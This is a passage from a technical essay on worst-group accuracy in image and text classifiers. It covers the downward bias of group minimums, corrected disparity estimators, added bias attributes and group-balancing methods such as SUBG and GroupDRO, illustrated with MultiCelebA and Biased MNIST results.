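| 1 | 4 | 500 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 83.4% | 82.3% |
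| 2 | 8 | 250 | 2.3 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 125 | 3.2 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 64 | 31 | 6.4 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 70.0% | 66.6% |

The normal approximation is rough with only 31 images per group, and the true figure in the last row would be about two points below the 70.0% shown. From one attribute to five, c_m slightly more than doubles while the standard error quadruples. Most of the fall in the worst-group score therefore comes from having fewer images per group, and only a larger test set can reverse that part of the fall.

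In this table, σ is pure measurement error, but Mussard and colleagues apply it to the observed group accuracies, which differ partly by chance and partly because some groups really are harder. The formula can't separate a drop caused by these real differences from a measurement artefact. They acknowledge that their assumption of identical groups often fails, and that with more groups it becomes more likely that one of them is truly difficult. They propose averaging the M lowest group accuracies instead of taking the single lowest, an idea covered again in the section on choosing between models.

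### The smallest group is often worst by luck

Real groups differ in size, and measured accuracy varies more by chance in the small ones. Suppose that seven groups have 250 test images each and an eighth has 25, and that the model's true accuracy is again 85% on all eight. The small group then has the lowest measured accuracy about one time in three, compared with one time in eight if all the groups were the same size. It also has the highest about one time in three, but WGA uses only the lowest group accuracy.

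Models often do worst on their rarest group, but the reason is hard to determine. Having few training examples does harm a group's accuracy, as experiments by Sagawa and colleagues showed. But a group that is rare in training is often rare in testing too, so its low score could also be due to chance. The confidence interval around the group's score helps somewhat. For a model with 80% unbiased accuracy, a score of 41.8% on 180 blond men is far too low to be bad luck, while a score of 70% on 25 images could easily be chance.

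Equal group sizes don't settle which group is worst either, if several are close to the bottom. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined this with a language model that labels text under different prompts. They gave every group in a test set the same number of examples and defined the groups by attribute alone, scoring each by the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Then they used the bootstrap, which imitates fresh test sets by drawing examples from the existing one with replacement, and checked how often the worst group stayed the worst. The figures are medians over the prompts:

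| Test data | Groups | Same group stays worst | Downward bias of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 8 identities | 47% | 1.31 points |
| MultiNLI | 10 genres | 91% | 0.12 points |
| Multilingual toxicity | 6 languages | 93% | 0.06 points |

MultiNLI has the most groups but nearly the smallest bias, because one genre ("verbatim", short pieces on linguistics) is clearly harder than the others and almost always has the lowest score. The bias is therefore largest when all groups have the same accuracy, as with the eight groups at 85%, and small when one group is much worse than the rest. On CivilComments, several identities have similar accuracies, and the worst group changes more often than not.

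Marchenko and Somov also isolated the effect of the number of groups by keeping the MultiNLI examples and the model's answers fixed and assigning the examples to groups at random. With the whole test set as one group, 17 of the 22 prompts from their search methods were significantly better than the original prompt, but none were with ten random groups. The average size of the differences didn't change, but the intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups, as expected from the standard error formula.

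### Measured gaps between groups are too large as well

When chance makes the lowest group score too low and the highest too high, it also exaggerates the gap between them. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that chance inflates nearly every common measure of disparity in a model's performance, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tried overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is more unfair across languages than across age groups simply because there are more languages.

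For one summary, the variance of the scores across groups, they could write down the error exactly. Let Y_k be the measured score of group k, μ_k its true score, σ_k its standard error and K the number of groups (here not the number of classes). Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2.$$

The measured variance in accuracy across groups is the real variance plus the average squared standard error. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the real variance is zero and the average squared standard error is 0.16/50 = 0.0032. Chance alone would then give the scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

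Since the error is known, one can subtract it. The corrected estimator is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\mu) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2, \qquad \hat\sigma_k^2 = \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k},$$

with any negative result set to zero. In the simulations by Lum and colleagues, its values centred on the truth. It does need groups of a reasonable size, though. The estimate of σ_k² is too small by a factor of (n_k − 1)/n_k on average, which is negligible for 50 people but a half for 2. For a group of one, Y_k is either 0 or 1, the estimate is zero, and the correction removes nothing.

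Lum and colleagues then tried to put an interval around the estimate with the bootstrap and found that it failed badly. A bootstrap sample starts from the measured scores, which already contain one dose of sampling error, and resampling adds another. For a group with true accuracy μ_k, the resampled score has a variance of

$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\sigma_k^2, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k},$$

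almost twice the original. In the example with 100 equal groups this is 0.0063, and subtracting the usual correction of about 0.0032 still leaves 0.003 of disparity that doesn't exist. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the whole expression instead, calculated from the resampled scores. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance this often:

| True scores | Group sizes | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
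|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | All 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| 10% to 90% | All 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then compared the share of high earners it identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which would indicate a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it.

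A naive bootstrap of WGA is also biased downward. For eight groups of 25 images, each with a true accuracy of 85%, the measured WGA averages about 75%, and the bootstrap values centre on about 71%. An interval built directly from their percentiles is therefore too low twice over, first from the original sampling and again from the resampling.

### Naming the worst group on one half and scoring it on the other

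No formula can remove the bias of WGA itself in every case. The expected value of any statistic calculated from the numbers of correct answers is a polynomial in the groups' true accuracies. The true WGA is the minimum of those accuracies, which is not a polynomial because it has a kink wherever two groups tie for lowest. So no such statistic has an expected value equal to the true WGA for all possible accuracies.

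One can, however, give up estimating the minimum and estimate something close to it. The bias arises because the same images both select the worst group and supply its score, so a group gets selected partly for its bad luck. Using different images for the two jobs breaks the link:

1. Split the test images of each group at random into halves A and B.
2. Find the group with the lowest accuracy on A.
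3. Report that group's accuracy on B, with its interval.

Luck in the selection on A doesn't affect the score on B, so the reported score is an unbiased estimate of the selected group's true accuracy. In the example where all eight groups have a true accuracy of 85%, the reported score averages 85% instead of 75%.

The split leaves only half of the images for the estimate, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2, from 2.7 to 3.8 points for blond men at 85% accuracy. Half B alone must now contain the 246 images needed for ±5 points, so the group needs 492 in total, and a group that makes up 0.22% of the data needs a test set of about 224,000. For the six Hispanic women over 80, each half has three patients.

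When the halves are small, the method is also likely to pick the wrong group, which pushes the score up because every other group has a true accuracy at least as high as the worst one's. Suppose seven groups have a true accuracy of 85% and one has 75%, with 50 test images each. Half A then has 25 images per group, and the method picks the bad group only about half the time. The reported score averages about 80%, five points too high, while the ordinary minimum over all 50 images per group averages about 73.5%, only 1.5 points too low. With 500 images per group, both averages are within a fraction of a point of 75%. Splitting the test set therefore protects well against false alarms about a model that treats all groups equally, but when images are scarce it often misses a group that the model does fail.

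Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the precision, although the two scores may then belong to different groups. Choosing the group from the validation set or from prior knowledge uses no test images, so all of them remain for scoring. But a validation set with the natural mix has the same rare groups, and the one that Holstege and colleagues use has only 13 waterbirds on land, which is little evidence to choose by. Marchenko and Somov used prior knowledge to predict, before collecting their multilingual data, that Amharic would be the worst of the six languages, and it was, at 72.1%. A fixed choice can go out of date, however, when the model or the prompt changes. One of their improved prompts raised Amharic to 78.2%, and German became the lowest at 74.5%.

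## When the score falls as attributes are added, has the model got worse?

Not necessarily. If someone adds an attribute to the list and scores the same model on the same test images again, its worst-group accuracy can fall although nothing about the model has changed. A falling score can have three causes:

- The finer groups separate out images that the model was already getting wrong.
- The training data have one more bias and fewer examples of each rare combination, so the model learns worse.
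- Each group has fewer test images, which makes the lowest measured score noisier and, as the last section showed, too low on average.

Only the second involves a worse model. Write M_k for a model trained on data with k biases, W_k(M) for the true WGA of a model M when k attributes define the groups, and Ŵ_k(M) for the measured one. The fall from k to k + 1 attributes then splits exactly into three parts:

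$$\hat W_k(M_k)-\hat W_{k+1}(M_{k+1}) = \underbrace{W_k(M_k)-W_{k+1}(M_k)}_{\text{finer groups}}+\underbrace{W_{k+1}(M_k)-W_{k+1}(M_{k+1})}_{\text{different training}}+\underbrace{E_{k+1}-E_k}_{\text{measurement}}$$

where E_k = W_k(M_k) − Ŵ_k(M_k) is how far the measurement falls short of the truth. The training part can have either sign. The measurement part is usually positive, since the shortfall tends to grow with the number of groups. The part due to finer groups can never be negative.

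### Why finer groups can't raise the minimum

Suppose a new attribute divides a group g into subgroups g₁, …, g_r, which make up shares w₁, …, w_r of it. The accuracy on g is then a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i\,\mathrm{Acc}(g_i)\;\ge\;\min_i \mathrm{Acc}(g_i).$$

An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so every old group contains a new group that is no more accurate. Let g* be the worst of the old groups. Then

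$$W_{k+1}(M)\;\le\;\min_i \mathrm{Acc}(g^*_i)\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}(g^*)\;=\;W_k(M).$$

WGA stays the same only if the model is equally accurate on every part of g* and no part of any other group falls below that level.

The drop can be large. If a model gets 90% of a group right, the 10% it gets wrong could all belong to a single subgroup. UrbanCars is a set of artificial pictures in which the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car. Alavi found that an ERM model lost about 8 points of accuracy on UrbanCars when only the background conflicted with the car type, 10 when only the object did, and 61 when both did.

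The same proof works for measured accuracies, so measured WGA will fall or stay the same even if the new attribute is a coin toss for each test image. When the coin splits a group of 250 images with a true accuracy of 85% roughly in half, the worse half scores about 83% on average. A lower score after adding an attribute is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the attribute matters.

The proof requires the groups to be full combinations of class and attribute values. Kim and colleagues instead score each pattern of Gs and Cs by averaging its accuracies on the two classes, so that the more common class doesn't dominate. Splitting a pattern can then raise the lowest score. Suppose 90% of the CC faces in each class have closed mouths, and the model gets 20% of closed-mouth faces and 80% of open-mouth faces right. CC then scores 26%. An open mouth is the guiding value for high cheekbones and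 a closed mouth is the guiding value for the other class, so CCC and CCG each contain closed mouths from one class and open mouths from the other. Both score 50%, although the lowest accuracy over the full groups has fallen from 26% to 20%.

### MultiCelebA: one model, scored twice

Results on MultiCelebA, the face dataset with gender and age biases, seem at first to show a model getting worse. The table gives accuracy on faces that conflict with every attribute considered, with standard deviations over three training runs. GroupDRO trains a model by putting extra weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

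| Model | Gender and age (CC) | With mouth (CCC) | With smiling (CCCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.0 ± 1.8% | 11.1 ± 2.8% | 6.0 ± 0.9% |
| GroupDRO | 74.6 ± 0.4% | 61.4 ± 2.9% | 29.6 ± 3.7% |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 82.6 ± 1.0% | 70.0 ± 0.6% | 43.1 ± 1.5% |

Kim and colleagues say that they trained with two attributes and used the third only for evaluation, and their appendix labels the four-attribute results the same way. The appendix also gives training times for their own method with three and four attributes, but no accuracies for those runs. However, they explain ERM's fall from 19.0% to 11.1% by the much smaller size of the smallest group, which sounds like a shortage of training data. The scores are consistent with using the third attribute only for evaluation. In-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their share of the training data, differs by at most 0.3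 points between the two-attribute and three-attribute results for every method reported in both, except simple upweighting.

For ERM, the point holds even without that statement, because ERM never uses bias labels. Adding a mouth label to the same training images would not change how it trains, so the training part of the decomposition is zero.

A shortage of examples could still be one reason why the model does badly on these faces, since only about 47 training images conflict on all three attributes. But there were just as few of them when the model scored 19%. That score was an average over faces that also conflict on the mouth and faces that don't. If the first kind make up about 32% of the test faces in CC, as the rounded training shares suggest, and the share is the same in both classes, then

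$$19.0 = 0.32 \times 11.1 + 0.68\,x,$$

which puts the accuracy on the other faces at x ≈ 23%. The model was already doing worse on one part of CC than on the other, and the third attribute made this visible.

The other possible explanation is sampling error. Kim and colleagues chose the CCC pattern in advance rather than taking the lowest of several scores, so the downward bias of the minimum doesn't apply, and sampling error could have raised the score as easily as lowered it. The size of that error depends on the number of test images, but Kim and colleagues list only the training counts. At an accuracy of 19%, the standard error is 7.8 points with 25 images and 2.8 points with 200, so a fall of 7.9 points would be easy to explain by chance with 25 images but hard to explain that way with 200.

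Most of the other methods fell further than ERM. Seven of the eight lost between 11 and 15 points from CC to CCC, and the eighth, which retrains only the last layer of an ERM model, lost 2. None of them had mouth labels in training, so a shortcut based on the mouth could have remained in all of them. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same images, and an unlucky sample of difficult faces would have lowered every score.

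### When the training data do get another bias

Testing whether more biases make a model worse requires changing the training data. *BAdd* (2024), which introduces a debiasing method, includes such a comparison. One of its datasets contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and each digit usually appears with its own background colour. In a second version, the colour of the digit itself is also biased. In the test sets, the colours are unrelated to the digit. The scores are ordinary accuracies, so neither finer groups nor a noisy minimum can affect them.

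When each colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, ordinary training reached 90.8% accuracy with one biased colour and 25.5% with two. Guessing would give 10%. Adding the second bias made the model much worse.

The cause could be the scarcity of examples that conflict with both colours, or the extra shortcut. Comparing training sets with similar shares of fully conflicting images helps to distinguish between these causes. The two-colour shares below assume that the colours conflict independently.

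| Images that conflict with every colour | One biased colour | Two biased colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.25% to 0.3% | 62.5% | 57.9% |
| 0.1% | 11.8% | – |
| 0.01% | – | 25.5% |

The results in the first two rows are fairly close, suggesting that scarcity causes much of the damage. But in the last two rows, two colours with 0.01% of fully conflicting images gave a better model than one colour with 0.1%. This is probably because about 2% of the images in the two-colour training set conflict with only one of the colours, and these still teach the model that each colour can be wrong. The number of images in the smallest group is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn about each bias.

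The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the test images in the second version have coloured digits too and may be harder to read.

### More labels can make a method worse

In a 2021 study, Shrestha and colleagues instead tested whether debiasing methods can cope with labels for more and more biases. They used Biased MNIST, their digit-reading task with seven biased attributes. They kept the training images, test images and metric the same, and changed only the number of attributes the methods had labels for, from one to seven. The metric was unbiased accuracy, so here too a fall can't come from finer test groups or from taking a minimum.

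The five methods use the labels in different ways:

- GroupDRO and upweighting both divide the training images into groups. Upweighting then divides the loss on each image by the size of its group.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow the same final classifier to work well in every group.
- RUBi trains a second network to predict the class from the bias labels alone, and gives more weight to the images where that network fails.
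- Learning Not to Learn (LNL) penalises the model if its internal features reveal the bias labels.

Ordinary training scored 42.0% throughout, because it doesn't use the labels. The averages over three seeds for the other methods were:

| Labelled attributes | GroupDRO | Upweighting | IRM | RUBi | LNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 21.5% | 38.3% | 34.5% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 16.1% | 34.3% | 27.9% | 10.0% |
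| 3 | 18.4% | 12.6% | 24.9% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 19.9% | 30.1% | 25.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 38.8% | 28.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 43.2% | 24.8% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 16.6% | 44.0% | 21.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Four of the five methods ended well below where they started, and RUBi and LNL dropped to the level of guessing. These are worse models. The data had the same seven biases throughout, but the way the methods used their labels changed.

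Shrestha and colleagues write that every method that used labels did worse than ordinary training. In the table above, LNL with one labelled attribute and upweighting with six and seven are exceptions. Upweighting got worse up to three attributes and then recovered completely.

The group sizes may explain this. Assume that the training set has 60,000 images, like the original MNIST. With all seven attributes labelled, about 67% of the images conflict on two or more attributes. These images typically belong to groups of one to three images, so their weights are nearly equal. The largest groups have almost 500 images each, and each of those images gets a weight of about 1/500. Upweighting therefore trains the model mostly on images with two or more conflicts. In that subset, each attribute indicates the correct class about 60% of the time instead of 70%, so the data are slightly less biased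 and we would expect a result slightly above that of ordinary training.

The experiment may exaggerate the failures because Shrestha and colleagues tuned each method's settings in a single run with one labelled attribute, then kept those settings for up to seven. Better settings might have prevented some of the collapses.

The methods were also tested on GQA-OOD, a visual question answering benchmark, with four ways of grouping the questions. The metric is the average of two accuracies, one on questions with common answers and one on questions with rare answers. Ordinary training scored 44.8%.

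| What defines the groups | Number | GroupDRO | Upweighting | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 46.9% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| Type of question | 115 | 10.8% | 26.4% | 40.4% |
| The answer itself | 1,833 | 28.6% | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| Type of question and main object | 133,328 | 19.4% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

With two groups, GroupDRO and IRM did slightly better than ordinary training. With more than a hundred, all three methods did worse. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of groups, because the rows also differ in what they group by. GroupDRO had its lowest score with 115 groups and did better with both 1,833 and 133,328. The only nested pair is the 115 question types and the 133,328 groups that subdivide them. From 115 to 133,328 groups, GroupDRO improved by 8.6 points, while upweighting lost 2.2 and IRM lost 6.6. Shrestha and colleagues also ran each GQA-OOD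 experiment only once because of the computation required, so the smaller differences could be due to the random seed.

Later methods show that labels for several biases needn't cause this kind of failure. During training, BAdd adds features that encode the known biases to the model's own features just before the final layer, rather than dividing the data into joint groups. The added features make the guiding images easy to classify, so the rest of the network is left to learn from the conflicting ones. After training, BAdd removes the added features and refits the final layer. On UrbanCars, its accuracy on images with both biases in conflict was 3.9 points below its in-distribution accuracy, compared with 16.4 points for GroupDRO. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) also reports gains in unbiased accuracy, with a method that first exposes several known biases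 and then suppresses the model's reliance on them.

The difficulty remains, however. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that correct a classifier built on the fixed image features of CLIP, a large pretrained model. On UrbanCars, most of these methods gave a lower WGA than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

### More styles are a different thing from more attributes

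Mussard and colleagues did raise the number of groups in both training and testing, up to 144. In their Stylized Meta-Album, which crosses K classes with K visual styles, the model has to recognise the subject whatever the style. They paired each class with one dominant style, and in training they kept all of its images in that style but only a fraction μ of those in each of the other styles. One class of birds, for example, had 428 training images in its dominant style and 43 in each of two others. The test set had equal numbers of images in every style, and they kept all versions of a photograph in the same split.

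They trained seven methods on eight datasets with K = 2, 4, 8 and 12, keeping μ at 10%. On the smaller datasets, such as textures and airplanes, WGA fell to zero or close to it as K grew, although average accuracy stayed fairly high. ERM also caught up with the other methods, and at K = 12 no method that trains without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that more varied examples make a model less reliant on shortcuts, and conclude that diversity improves fairness.

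Neither result says much about adding attributes, because K is the number of values of a single attribute, style. Raising K also changes several other things. A class with n images in its dominant style has μn in each of the K − 1 others, so the dominant style's share of the class is

$$\frac{n}{n+(K-1)\mu n}=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\mu}.$$

| K | Groups | Dominant style's share of its class (μ = 10%) | Accuracy of guessing |
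|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 91% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 77% | 25% |
| 8 | 64 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 144 | 48% | 8.3% |

The bias gets weaker as K grows. At K = 2 the dominant style nearly always identifies the class, but at K = 12 more than half of each class has some other style. This alone could explain why ERM catches up, without any benefit from diversity itself. The rare groups also don't shrink, since each still has μn training images. Adding bias attributes would instead leave fewer and fewer images in the rarest combination.

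The task gets harder too, because the model has to choose between 12 classes instead of 2. The groups at K = 4 are also not subdivisions of those at K = 2, so the proof about finer groups doesn't apply and WGA can rise. Mussard and colleagues give detailed results on six datasets for a method that cuts every training group to the size of the smallest, and on four of the six WGA was higher at K = 4 than at K = 2. For airplanes it rose from 52.6% to 69.4%, then fell to 21.5% at K = 8. For textures it fell at both steps, from 54.3% to 33.3% to 4.3%.

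The models with scores near zero really were failing on at least one group, because noise alone would rarely produce scores that low. The texture dataset has about 120 photographs per class, of which 30% go to the test set, so a group has at most about 36 test images. If a model had a true accuracy of 60% on all 144 groups, and each group had 36 test images, the expected minimum would be about 38%. Mussard and colleagues also cut some classes to as little as 30% of their images, which would leave about 11 test images per group. Even if every group were that small, the expected minimum would be 21%, and a zero would turn up in fewer than one test set in a hundred. These figures treat the groups as independent, but the groups of one class show the same photographs in different styles, which makes very low minimums even rarer.

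Their second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of training. They fixed K at 2 and set μ to 5%, 10% and 20%. The task, the groups and the test set stay the same, so any change in the true WGA has to come from training. At 5%, WGA dropped sharply for every method. Lowering μ from 20% to 5% leaves fewer rare examples, but it also strengthens the bias by raising the share of a class in the dominant style from 83% to 95%, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the drop.

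### An experiment for each cause

Finer groups are the easiest explanation to test, because no one has to train anything. An evaluator can score the same model on the same test images, first with the old groups and then with the new attribute added. Splitting the groups can lower WGA by chance, so the test needs a control. The evaluator shuffles the new attribute's labels among the images within each old group, scores the model again, and repeats this a few thousand times. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the new groups, and therefore the noise, but breaks any connection between the attribute and the model's mistakes. If the real labels give a lower WGA than 95% of the shuffles, the attribute has probably exposed a real failure. Kim and colleagues could run this test on their existing ERM models by shuffling the mouth labels within each combination of class, gender and age.

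Measuring the effect of training on a third bias requires new models and a fixed test. One could build two training sets of the same size, with the same mix of class, gender and age. In the first, the mouth would be unrelated to the class within each combination of gender and age. In the second, it would be strongly correlated with the class. Several models would be trained on each set and tested on the same images, divided into the same 16 groups. A consistent difference between the two sets of models would be the damage done by the third bias. A third training set could separate the effect of the added shortcut from the effect of having fewer faces that conflict on all three attributes. It would be a copy of the first set, with enough of those faces replaced by others to match the number in the second.

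To isolate measurement error, one can keep the model and the groups fixed, repeatedly draw 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per group from a large test set, and plot the average WGA against the number of images. Since only the number of images changes, any rise in the curve is due to measurement. If the curve is still rising at 200, the test set needs more than 200 images per group.

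## What does balanced sampling repair?

Balanced sampling in training keeps the common groups from dominating the loss, but it can't supply rare examples that nobody collected. In testing, it makes the group accuracies about equally precise, but it requires discarding images of the common combinations unless someone can produce more images of the rare ones.

### Ways to balance a training set

Under ERM, MultiCelebA's 40 young women without high cheekbones have 0.06% of the total weight. The usual remedies try to give rare groups more influence. Let n be the number of training images and n_g the number in group g.

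- Subsampling (SUBG) finds the smallest group, keeps a random selection of that many images from every other group, and trains on those alone. For MultiCelebA's eight groups this leaves 8 × 40 = 320 images.
- Upsampling keeps every image but draws those from rare groups more often, with a probability proportional to 1/n_g.
- Group-balanced mini-batches do the same within every training step. A batch of 512 images then has 64 from each of eight groups.
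- Upweighting draws images at their natural frequency and multiplies the loss on each by n/n_g, which is 1.5 for the largest group in MultiCelebA and 1,674 for the smallest.
- GroupDRO changes the weights as training goes on. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's average loss and η a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to one. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays 1 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of 2.7 every 100 steps.

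Upsampling, balanced batches and upweighting all have the same goal. Writing ℓ_i for the loss on image i, the upweighted average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{n}{n_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i \;=\; \sum_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i \;=\; \sum_g L_g,$$

and drawing every group equally often gives the same sum on average, divided by the number of groups. In practice upweighting is more erratic. Only about one natural batch of 512 in four contains an image from MultiCelebA's smallest group, and that image then counts 1,674 times.

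### How much subsampling throws away

Suppose that k independent attributes each conflict in a share q of the images. The rarest of the 2^k patterns has a share of q^k, and cutting every pattern to that size keeps

$$2^k \times q^k = (2q)^k$$

of the data. At q = 4.7% this is 9.4% with one attribute, 0.88% with two and 0.08% with three. Out of 66,952 images, it would leave about 6,300, 590 and 56. The last 56 are spread over eight patterns, seven images in each.

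SUBG normally also divides the patterns by class, so the rarer class limits how much data it keeps. With two classes, the rarer having a share π, SUBG keeps a fraction 2π(2q)^k of the data. For MultiCelebA, π = 26.7%, which gives 0.47%, close to the 0.48% (320 images) that SUBG actually keeps. If any group is empty, SUBG keeps nothing and the weight n/n_g is undefined, so users have to leave empty groups out.

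### The same 40 faces, many times over

Upsampling discards no images, but the smallest group still has only 40 faces. After 66,952 draws, each of those faces has appeared about 209 times, while each image in the largest group has had about a one-in-six chance of appearing at all.

Those repeats add no information about the group. Suppose that a given model's losses on single images of this kind have variance σ². If we draw N times with replacement from n_g collected images, the average loss has variance

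$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{n_g}\right)$$

around the true average for the group. More draws shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. Only new images can reduce it.

Repetition can also do harm, because a large network can memorise 40 faces. The training loss on those faces then falls almost to zero, so even a weight of 1,674 has little effect. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the plain average of the group losses and found that the gap between training loss and test loss depended on group size, which they attribute to small groups being easier to memorise.

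GroupDRO is especially vulnerable to this problem because it uses training loss to set group weights. Kim and colleagues tracked these weights on MultiCelebA and found that they fell during training for both groups in the all-conflicting CC pattern, because those groups had low losses early on. The usual defence is a strong penalty on large model parameters, which makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues report that this works with one bias but not with several, where the smallest groups are tiny.

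### How the methods compare on MultiCelebA

The table gives accuracy with two biases, averaged over three runs. The first letter of each pattern stands for gender and the second for age. The natural mix weights the groups as in training.

| Method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Average of the four | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0 ± 1.8% | 66.2% | 97.0% |
| Upsampling | 79.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 75.6 ± 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
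| Upweighting | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7 ± 3.6% | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| GroupDRO | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6 ± 0.4% | 78.4% | 83.5% |
| SUBG | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 78.0 ± 1.2% | 77.7% | 80.3% |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6 ± 1.0% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

(Kim and colleagues print 63.8% as ERM's average, but its four accuracies average 66.2%.)

Balancing works here. All four standard methods raise accuracy on CC by more than 55 points and bring accuracy on the patterns to within a few points of each other. But they lose 13 to 17 points on the natural mix, where the shortcuts give the right answer for most faces.

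SUBG trained on only 320 images, yet it surprisingly came within two points of the average accuracy of methods that had all 66,952. The other 66,632 images apparently added very little once the shortcuts stopped helping. It helped that the network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and so had less to learn from the faces.

But SUBG did worse than the other three methods on UrbanCars, the artificial car pictures with two biases. The smallest training group there has 10 images, so SUBG is left with only 80. It scored 64.8% on CC, while the others scored 75.2% to 80.0%. On the natural mix it scored 71.1%, and the others all exceeded 91%. Eighty images seem to be too few, although the datasets differ in more than size.

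Another approach, DFR, retrains only the last layer of an ERM model on a balanced subset. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning, which is that the network's features often contain enough information about the object but the last layer uses them badly. In tests by Kim and colleagues, DFR reached a WGA of 90.2% on Waterbirds. On MultiCelebA it reached only 28.5% on CC, and its 46.7% on CG was worse than ERM's result. Kim and colleagues conclude that ERM's features aren't good enough when there are two biases. Memorisation is another possible explanation, because they took the balanced subset from images that the network had already trained on. But they did the same on Waterbirds, whose smallest group has only 56 images, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Retraining the last layer on held-out faces would help to show how much memorisation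 contributes.

### Fewer and larger groups

Kim and colleagues' method balances the four patterns instead of the eight groups. Each pattern contains both classes, so the smallest pattern has 150 images, while the smallest group has 40. Balancing patterns reduces the number of sets even more when there are more classes. On Multi-Color MNIST, where the colours of the two background halves correlate with the digit, they count 40 groups for GroupDRO and 4 for their method.

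Training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equally many images from each pattern, and compute the loss L_g on each.
2. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of these losses, with weights w_g that add up to one.
3. Every ten steps on MultiCelebA, adjust the weights to reduce

$$\sum_g w_g L_g + \lambda\,\Big\lVert \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g \Big\rVert^2.$$

The gradient ∇L_g is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises L_g fastest. When the weighted gradients cancel out, no small change to the model can improve every pattern at once. The second term moves the weights towards values where this happens, and λ, which also changes during training, controls how much this term counts. The first term gives more weight to the patterns with the lowest training loss. Here the lowest loss is on CC, because the model has memorised it, so the weight on CC rises during training,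 whereas under GroupDRO it falls.

To find out whether the coarser grouping explains the gain, Kim and colleagues also tried it with other methods, and tried their own method with the usual groups. These are the accuracies on CC:

| How the groups are balanced | Eight groups | Four patterns |
|---|---|---|
| SUBG | 78.0% | 67.0% |
| GroupDRO | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Fixed equal weights | 78.7% (upweighting) | 78.4% |
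| Weights adjusted as above | 78.5% | 82.6% |

The gain requires both the four-pattern grouping and the adjusted weights. Grouping by the four patterns made no difference with fixed weights and made results worse with SUBG and GroupDRO. The adjusted weights did not help with eight groups.

SUBG lost 11 points even though the coarser grouping let it keep 600 images instead of 320. The likely reason is class imbalance. About 73% of the faces in every pattern have high cheekbones, and equalising the pattern sizes doesn't change that proportion, but the accuracy on a pattern weights both classes equally.

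A further ablation suggests that the gradient term does most of the work. Used alone it is an older algorithm called MGDA, and with the four patterns it scored 82.3 ± 3.2% on CC. The first term alone scored 78.0%. Nor does the full method win everywhere: on Multi-Color MNIST it reached 48.1% on CC and GroupDRO 52.3%. (The next section looks at how far three runs can support differences of this size.)

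### SUBG against GroupDRO with many groups

Mussard and colleagues compared the two methods on their stylised photographs. With two classes, two styles and rare groups 5% the size of the dominant ones, SUBG had the best WGA of all seven methods on six of eight datasets, often by a large margin. GroupDRO did best on the other two, dogs and diseased plants, but SUBG overtook it on both with eight classes and styles. When the rare groups were less rare, the methods gave similar results.

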